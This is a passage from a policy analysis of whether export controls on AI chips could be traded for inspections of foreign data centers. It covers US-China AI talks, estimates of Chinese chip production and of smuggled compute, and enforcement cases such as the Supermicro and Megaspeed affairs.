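| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, November 10 | Washington expects to compare ways of testing models before release | Any commitment to share results |
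| Human control of military AI | Bessent, November 20 | A human must be involved in major military actions | A written text and a way to monitor compliance |
| Joint guardrails | Trump, November 20 | The two presidents intend to agree on some | Content, timing and how they would apply |

None of these items includes inspection. The first two come from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet also commits the two countries to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but this describes their relations as a whole and does not entitle either country to inspect the other's data centers.

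The incident channel relies on each government to report its own problems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government could hide an embarrassing accident without breaking any published term.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods, which may be more useful for later audits. If both countries tested models for dangerous skills in the same way, each would at least understand the other's results, and neither would have to show the other a model. Another round of the dialogue was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

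Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should stay in charge of military AI would be very hard to inspect, because an inspector would need to see how each country's forces make decisions. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Neither side has explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

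In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China's foreign ministry said Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI risks together and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the account, so Trump's guardrails were at most an intention to negotiate.

The sequence of events weakens the objection that chip restrictions would end the talks. Beijing condemned the remote access rule on November 17 and threatened to retaliate, yet Xi greeted Trump warmly at the airport the next day and still called for cooperation on AI safety. The talks had not ended by early December. But nobody had offered to relax the restrictions in exchange for inspections, so the summit did not show whether China would accept such a trade.

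### What a neutral inspectorate would change

A government that refuses American inspectors might accept international ones. China already accepts international inspections for chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries them out, lets each member reject particular inspectors in advance. When an inspection is made at another member's request, the host can also cover sensitive equipment if it makes a reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

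The United States accepts international chemical weapons inspectors, with reservations. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. A future American government might well demand similar exceptions for AI, and China would then want them too.

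A neutral body would deal best with the objection to American jurisdiction. It could also treat countries more equally, but only if it inspected American developers on the same terms as everyone else. It would reduce the fear of spying but not remove it. American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq during the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, as reports in 1999 revealed. An AI inspectorate would have to hire people who understand frontier models, and many of them have worked for the companies it would inspect.

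Neutral inspectors would do little about back doors, because the chips would still come from Nvidia. They would not make supply more secure either, unless Washington promised to keep selling to states that passed inspection. Washington and Beijing also might not agree on which body was neutral. Washington is unlikely to trust one that China founded and hosts in Shanghai, and Beijing would distrust one run by the supplier coalition.

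Trump's remarks in November suggest he would prefer a bilateral deal. In Shenzhen he rejected "globalist" rules, then described the guardrails as something he and Xi would do, "the two of us". These positions are consistent if he objects to international bodies but not to a bargain with China. A bilateral inspection agreement might then be easier to negotiate than a neutral inspectorate, but smaller states would have no say in it, and each side would have to admit inspectors from the rival it trusts least.

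## Whether refusing states can do without foreign compute

China is the only refusing state that makes AI chips in large numbers. In 2026 its chip designers will probably supply added computing power equal to a little over 1 million Nvidia H100s, about 5% of what Nvidia alone will ship. Chinese companies want far more than that, but the Chinese government has kept out most of the H200s that the United States was willing to sell, so a shortage of chips does not by itself make a government accept an offer.

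### How many chips China makes

Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It estimated how much memory of each kind Huawei could get, then calculated how many chips that memory would support. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million.

Huawei's Ascend chips are slower than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI converts both to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's to 23 million.

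In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire worked from published forecasts. His middle case uses the high end of those forecasts, and his high case doubles that. He wants the export controls to stay, but his figures are close to Epoch AI's.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | Computing power relative to Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4–5% |
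| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 1.5 million | Under 4% (6% at most) |
| Epoch AI, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | 240,000 | About 0.5% |

Jeffrey Kessler, the American official who oversees BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to UDN's *美商務部談出口管制 限縮華為AI晶片產量*. The market researcher IDC later counted 812,000, according to *Huawei потеснила Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-процессоров* (Многословный, 2026). Kessler's estimate may have been closer to what Chinese factories could make alone. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processor dies from TSMC, which Huawei had obtained through a front company, and memory from South Korea.

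Other Chinese designers are much smaller. IDC's 2025 count gives Alibaba 265,000 chips, and Baidu and Cambricon about 116,000 each. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic AI compute at about 80%, so all Chinese designers together would produce:

880,000 H100e ÷ 0.80 = 1.1 million H100e

That is about 4.8% of Nvidia's output. Their share of all new AI compute is lower, because Google, Amazon and AMD also supply chips.

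Part of this output depends on foreign memory that China may not be able to get again. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, about 430,000 use memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and about 80,000 use memory that Epoch AI thinks smugglers supplied in 2026, though it calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. The other 990,000 are Ascend 950s with Chinese memory. Each is about half as fast as an H100, so together they provide roughly 500,000 H100e. This is the best available estimate of what Huawei could make in 2026 without new or stockpiled foreign memory.

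### Why output is hard to raise

Huawei's best chip performs about 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, while Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion, nearly seven times as many. Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. If Huawei's chip costs $20,000 and the B300 costs $40,000, the B300 performs only 3.4 times as many operations per dollar, and the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

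Lithography accounts for part of the gap. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with older ones. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own extreme ultraviolet machines in production until after 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had completed a prototype, which could produce working chips between 2028 and 2030.

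A larger chip would be faster, but it is also more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone processors with an area of 137 square millimeters work. If defects are equally common everywhere on the wafer, the share of larger dies that work is:

share that work = 0.70^(area ÷ 137)

For a die of 800 square millimeters, near the largest that lithography machines can print, the share that work is only 12%. Huawei cut its dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters with the Ascend 950, which on the same assumption would raise the share that work from about 18% to 35%. SMIC does not publish its yields, but Huawei's choice suggests that low yields are a serious problem.

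Even so, SMIC could probably supply more processor dies than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else.

High-bandwidth memory is scarcer. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, is expanding quickly from a small base. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

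In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese wafers going into this memory as at the end of 2026, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100e. Epoch AI compares this with Nvidia's expected output of nearly 100 million in 2028, so Huawei would still be far behind. But 12–18 million H100e is roughly as much AI compute as the whole world had at the start of 2026. That should worry an official who wants inspectors admitted to Chinese data centers more than the gap with Nvidia, which matters for keeping an American lead, because a state can stop needing foreign chips for a particular project long before it catches up with Nvidia.

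### What China could do with the compute it has

China's share of the world's existing AI compute is larger than its share of current production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It says this would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million.

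The world had more than 15 million H100e by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Google has about 5 million, or a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which implies a world total of about 20 million. China's share is therefore about 10% to 13%, or 7% to 9% without the smuggled chips. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, attributes a higher estimate of about 15% to Epoch AI. That estimate may come from an older database of large computing clusters, which covers only 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance, according to the anonymous site *US vs China*.

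China's stock includes chips that Nvidia sold legally. After the first export controls in 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers by slowing the links between chips, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recounts. BIS restricted those chips a year later, but the ones already in China still work.

Two million H100e is not much for a country of China's size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million. But a single project needs much less than a country does. Suppose a Chinese developer wanted to repeat the training of Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If it had 100,000 H100e and got 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the run would take:

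5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40) ≈ 1.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about five months

That is under a tenth of what Chinese chip designers will add in 2026. Beijing could reserve enough chips for a state or military project of that size even while its companies were short of them, and those are the projects it would least want foreigners to inspect.

The calculation overstates the performance of Chinese chips, because H100-equivalents measure peak speed. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia's chips. Huawei's software has presumably improved since then, but a developer with a choice would still train on Nvidia's.

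McGuire says China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If China could buy freely and took the same share of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would get 4.6–5.8 million H100e. Adding domestic production gives a total of 5.7–6.9 million, of which Chinese designers would supply only 16% to 19%. On quantity alone, China therefore looks like it should accept quite demanding terms, but its leaders have behaved very differently.

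### How China treated the chips it was offered

The first test was Nvidia's H20 chip, which Chinese regulators questioned the company about and discouraged buyers from purchasing. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had also told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. In October the newspaper reported that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month.

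McGuire thinks the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. If so, it worked, because in December 2025 President Trump agreed to sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20.

But Beijing kept most H200s out too. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let them in. Washington later approved ten Chinese companies as buyers. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* reports that deliveries were held up by customs disputes and American demands to control how buyers used the chips, while Chinese officials recommended domestic chips. On July 14, Kessler told a House committee that a very small number of H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong, according to UDN's *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定*.

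Beijing then relaxed its position a little. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report by The Information that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy a limited number of Nvidia chips for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running finished models.

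AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Yet Reuters' sources said about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. That is far more than Nvidia's sales imply, so either Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of those chips as sold or the sources' number is too high.

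If the number is right, the chips in Hong Kong had about two thirds of the computing power that Huawei will produce in 2026. Chinese companies wanted them. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial mainland market, roughly three times its price a year earlier. In November Nvidia stopped shipping Hopper chips to China without explaining why.

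The H200 terms did not require outside inspectors in Chinese data centers, and Beijing still held back most of the chips. Adding an audit would make the offer less attractive to a government that had already mostly turned it down, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to trade chips for audits.

Chinese companies and the Chinese government also weigh such an offer differently. A company that can't get chips loses customers to its competitors, so it might accept an inspector. The government, which decides what gets through customs, also has to consider Huawei's home market and the risk of a later cut-off. The acceptance inequality includes that risk as a reason to refuse, but not the wish to protect a domestic supplier. China's behavior makes more sense when both are included.

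Bargaining tactics explain Beijing's treatment of the H200 less well than its treatment of the H20. Beijing let in limited numbers of H200s for training and told companies to run models on domestic chips. It may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but this looks more like buying only what its own industry can't yet replace. If so, suppliers would have the most influence over China through training chips, probably ones better than the H200.

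Companies also look for foreign chips that come with fewer conditions. CNA says ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. These cards are less powerful and comply with American export rules. An audit condition on the best chips would have less effect if buyers could get enough weaker chips without one.

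### What Chinese models show about compute

By some measures, Chinese models are close behind American ones. *US vs China* cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which put the gap between the top models at 2.7 percentage points, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 in early 2023. The 2026 figure comes at least partly from a public leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer, so it may miss differences on hard tasks. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023.

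One might conclude that compute hardly matters, since Chinese developers have got this close with about a tenth of the world's supply. Some of the closeness does come from efficiency. A common approximation for the operations needed to train a model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (a word fragment), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1, yet the two models performed at a similar level. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) suggests that chip scarcity probably encouraged many such innovations in China. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers, who have far more chips, can use them too.

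Distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) also narrows the gap, because it saves a developer some of the work that went into the stronger model. It still requires access to that model, so it is much better for following the leader than for overtaking it.

Chinese developers have also used foreign chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models, suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the study is right, those models are weak evidence of what China could do on its own. Developers have also rented chips abroad. When BIS restricted such rentals in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint. Both companies would like looser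 controls, but the high price of H200 servers supports their complaint.

Domestic chips are more useful for running models than for training them. Huawei designed the 950PR, a version of its Ascend 950 chip, for the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt. This stage requires many calculations for each piece of data moved, so the chip can use slower memory, which China makes in larger quantities. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before it released its V4 model in April 2026, and that Alibaba's and Tencent's clouds offered the model within hours of its release.

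As developers spend a larger share of their compute on running models, domestic chips can meet more of China's demand and free Nvidia chips for training. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, describes a market that is already dividing this way. But a shortage of compute for running models can also slow development, because developers now often train a model by running it on huge numbers of problems.

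Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips, together with efforts to limit distillation, could widen the gap through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom expert, told Global Times that the gap "could persist for quite some time", though he thinks China can match or beat the United States at making practical models affordable. If Chinese models stay about seven months behind through 2027 with little new foreign compute, that will be good evidence that China can do without foreign compute.

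### Russia, Iran and the Gulf states

Russia and Iran make almost no AI chips. Russian designers relied on TSMC until Taiwan joined the sanctions in 2022, and Iran has no factory that can make advanced chips. Yandex's Chervonenkis, a large Russian supercomputer on the public rankings, has 1,592 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, equivalent to about 500 H100s. Russia surely has more AI chips than this, including smuggled ones, but probably far too few to train a frontier model.

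Huawei could in principle supply refusing states with AI chips. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in 2026 that it had no plans to export them on a large scale because it could not meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Some countries with urgent needs might still get limited quantities. If Chinese production grows as fast as in the optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei could become a much more important source.

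So Russia and Iran should be easier to influence than China, but no supplier has offered them chips in exchange for audits. Both are under American arms embargoes, and an official who proposed selling advanced chips to either would face fierce opposition at home.

Refusing states can also get capable AI without training it. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and a server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so anyone with one such server can download the model and run it. Serving a whole country would take far more servers, but an intelligence agency might not need that many. Withholding chips from Russia therefore does more to prevent it from training a frontier model than from using someone else's.

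The Gulf states have plenty of money but no advanced chip production. They couldn't quickly start making their own chips, because a new foundry would need equipment from the same few countries that chip production depends on now. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 Nvidia GB300s the United States planned to sell the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had about half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. One approved sale can thus give a small state as much compute as China takes months to manufacture.

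That gives suppliers a lot of influence. In late 2023 the Emirati AI company G42 said it was phasing out Chinese hardware to protect its access to American technology. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following year, under security terms backed by the US and Emirati governments. G42 did not agree to an independent examination of its models, but it did give up a rival supplier to keep the American one, a bigger concession than Beijing would make to get the H200.

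### Whether restrictions created the substitute

Huang and others argue that American restrictions pushed China to replace American chips, and the timing fits. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute before the controls. IDC puts Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in China at 95% in 2022 and 55% in 2025. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

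China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, announced in 2015, led to a goal of 70% domestic production. Huawei first released CANN, its software for programming Ascend chips, in 2018. By then Washington had temporarily cut off the Chinese telecom company ZTE, which gave Chinese leaders some reason to fear controls, but the fund and the plan came before that.

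The Chinese government wanted domestic chips all along, but Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's because they were better. American controls restricted what those companies could buy, and Beijing's own limits on the H20 and H200 then also pushed them toward domestic chips. It is therefore hard to say how much of Nvidia's lost market share the American controls caused.

Forecasts by the research firm Bernstein seem to support Huang, but they are also consistent with Huawei selling as many chips whether or not the United States allows H200 sales. ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов* reports that Bernstein expected Huawei to take 55–60% of the Chinese market in 2026 if the United States barred the H200, but only 45–48% if it allowed sales. If Huawei sold the same amount either way and H200 sales made the market about 24% larger, Huawei's share would fall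 from 57.5% to 46.5%, the midpoints of those ranges. It is plausible that Huawei's sales would stay the same, because its output in 2026 depends mainly on how much memory it can get, and Chinese companies want more chips than it can make.

Withholding finished chips gives Huawei more customers, while withholding high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines limits how many of them it can serve. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that Chinese access to advanced chipmaking, memory and packaging remains severely constrained, and that the gap between demand and supply is growing. Suppliers could therefore offer China finished chips in exchange for audits and keep the controls on memory and lithography machines, which would slow the growth of a domestic alternative.

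The restrictions have probably sped up Chinese software development more than Chinese chip production. Nvidia improved its software by working with demanding customers who found its faults, and Huawei now has customers like that too. DeepSeek gave Huawei's engineers early access to V4 so they could prepare for the model, but did not give Nvidia or AMD the same access. Once a developer has rewritten its code for Ascend chips, it has less reason to accept Nvidia chips, especially if it must also accept inspection.

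## Evasion and enforcement

Perhaps a third of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025 had entered the country in breach of American export controls. A state that can smuggle chips or quietly rent them can get them without admitting an auditor, so evasion weakens any condition a supplier sets. How much it does so depends on how many chips investigators miss and how long a buyer can use them before anyone acts.

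### How restricted buyers got chips

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to the American server maker Supermicro: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager in Taiwan, and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. According to Fox News' *Feds charge 3 in $2.5b scheme to smuggle US AI tech*, the men allegedly had a Southeast Asian company order $2.5 billion worth of servers as part of a scheme to supply China. False documents allegedly named that company as the end user, and inspectors who came to look for the servers allegedly saw dummy servers instead.

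Prosecutors gave a specific figure for only part of this, $510 million worth of servers that they say reached China within a few weeks in 2025. They also alleged that the company could not have stored or used the quantities it was buying, and that most of its servers went to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth got there.

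Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun pleaded guilty and that Liaw denies the charges. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which says the alleged conduct violated its policies. But the buyer accounted for 5% of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). In May 2025, BIS told sellers to be suspicious of data center customers that cannot show they have the power, cooling and space for what they order. If the prosecutors are right, this customer would have failed that test, but it had already bought many servers by then.

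Operation Gatekeeper was a smaller case with a clearer result. In December 2025, CyberScoop reported, the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in a case involving $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. The announcement came the same day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Epoch AI, relying on the plea deal, counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China. At about $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $53 million, a third of the total. The department also said it had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, so agents probably stopped a good part of the rest.

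Huawei instead got chips through a foundry. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, but BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), citing government officials, later reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies.

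Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2 million dies would be enough for a million chips. DeepSeek's researchers measured the chip at 60% of an H100's performance, so a million would match about 600,000 H100s, nearly as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China through 2025. This is an upper limit, because Huawei would have lost some dies in packaging and needed memory for the rest. Still, one failure to find out whom a design was for may have mattered as much as two years of smuggling. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

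Foreign subsidiaries complicate a seller's checks, because a subsidiary's name may not appear on any list even if its parent's does. According to IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'*, Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Washington blacklisted in November 2026, bought equipment from Aivres Systems, an American supplier with ownership links to the Chinese server maker Inspur. The purchases came after BIS listed Inspur in 2023, but buying from Aivres was not in itself a violation.

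Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, often through subsidiaries. Washington allowed such deals for years, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Most rentals before the remote access rule of November 2026 were therefore a legal way around the controls.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers simulated one route in which shell companies buy small lots from resellers and another in which front cloud companies buy large quantities directly and pass some of them on. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though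 they warn that sellers' claims are probably unreliable.

Epoch AI estimated the total compute diverted to China through 2025 in two ways. It first added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which come to about 282,000 H100e. It discounted these for false claims and for chips that never reached China, then scaled the result up for undetected cases. Its median assumption was that detected cases were 25% of the diverted compute, with a range of 10% to 80%, which gives about 530,000 H100e. The 25% is little more than an informed guess, because it comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

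The second method starts with sellers in China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives:

75 vendors × 1,560 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The full calculation for both years gives about 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI blends the two results into its median of 660,000.

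| Estimate (90% range in brackets) | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its assumptions about vendors largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

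Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips rose by two thirds from 2024 to 2025, but the chips' total computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents, because smugglers had moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If customs officers had caught the same fraction of shipments in both years, three times as much compute would have got past them in 2025 as in 2024.

Customs statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the same compute per dollar as the servers in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100e. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap this large fits the other evidence.

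Nvidia's Singapore billings are better known but much weaker evidence that chips reached China. Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to customers in Singapore in the year to January 2025, or 18% of its revenue, but shipped less than 2% there. Nvidia said customers used Singapore to centralize their invoices. Two senators reasonably asked the company on December 2, 2026 where the chips had gone, but a billing address in Singapore does not suggest that they went to China rather than, say, Malaysia or the United States.

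### Estimates of rented compute

No good public estimate exists of how much compute Chinese firms rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 through 2025 were available for rent worldwide. Chinese rentals cannot exceed that figure and are surely far below it, since other customers rent most of this capacity. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses rented compute without something like a know-your-customer scheme.

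Megaspeed's internal records give a better idea of scale. Reuters reviewed 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. According to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, one was a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems, part of an agreement to supply compute to Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. That is about $3.5 million per system. A server with eight chips costs only a few hundred thousand dollars, so these were probably racks of 72 chips:

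440 racks × 72 chips × 36,000 TPP ≈ 1.14 billion TPP, or about 72,000 H100e

This is 95 times the limit in the new remote access rule. Another entry records a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems, which would add about 100,000 H100e if they were the same kind. Together, these two entries, which involve one provider and one customer, would equal about a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips. But some of the commitments in the records overlap, and Megaspeed may not have completed them all. The records do not show who used the compute or that any hardware reached China.

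### The Megaspeed affair

The Information reported that in 2022 Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang, whose cloud business was to rent Nvidia hardware to Alibaba. A separate company, which later became Megaspeed, owned the hardware. The introduction came before the first broad chip controls, when Alibaba could still buy the chips itself.

By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000, mostly Blackwells, would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. They could have been in storage or at other sites, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

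The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put it on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS officials and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer* takes these dates from a joint statement by the two departments, which announced no charges.

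What happened next is in dispute. In August 2025 Nvidia contacted the investigators directly and asked to meet one of them. It told them that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had approved the contact, a Commerce official told Reuters, as Hindustan Times' *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* reports. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its investigation and transferred it to Justice after Nvidia's representatives got in touch. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "by the book", and Nvidia says it routinely consults officials. None of the congressional inquiries into the matter had established improper influence, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?*

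In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about Megaspeed's suspected diversion of chips to China. More than a year later, Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List.

The situation changed with the scandal over Jensen Huang's reported relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials had concluded she was passing information to Beijing, which China denies. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12. Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) notes that nobody had accused him or Nvidia of export violations.

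Treasury Secretary Bessent complained on television the next day that Commerce still had not listed Megaspeed. Commerce listed it on November 23, along with Apex and five other companies. Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's reinstatement the same day. According to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026), Nvidia's board said senior government officials had convinced it that his return posed no risk to national security, but the board is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence operation targeted him.

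The public evidence of delay is much stronger than that of smuggling. Seventeen months passed between the inspection and the listing. If the 50,000 missing chips had gone to a single cluster in China, that cluster could have completed a training run the size of Grok 4's in a little over four months, or nearly four such runs while Commerce was deciding. Nvidia's "no sell" decision came much sooner, but it did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had.

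### What BIS can inspect

In mid-2025 BIS had a total annual budget of $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS spent $55 million a year on enforcing export controls. In 2023, according to an earlier CNAS paper, the agency had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, where much of the suspected diversion later took place.

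These officers carry out end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to confirm that goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. BIS completes well over a thousand of these checks a year, covering all kinds of goods. An end-use check on a data center is a simple chip audit, and BIS needs the host government's cooperation to do one.

China often delayed these checks for months or years. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, it would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade harder, and after another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List. China's commerce ministry then began to cooperate, and that December BIS removed about 25 Chinese organizations from the Unverified List after completing its checks. Russia did not cooperate, and BIS moved nine Russian organizations to the Entity List.

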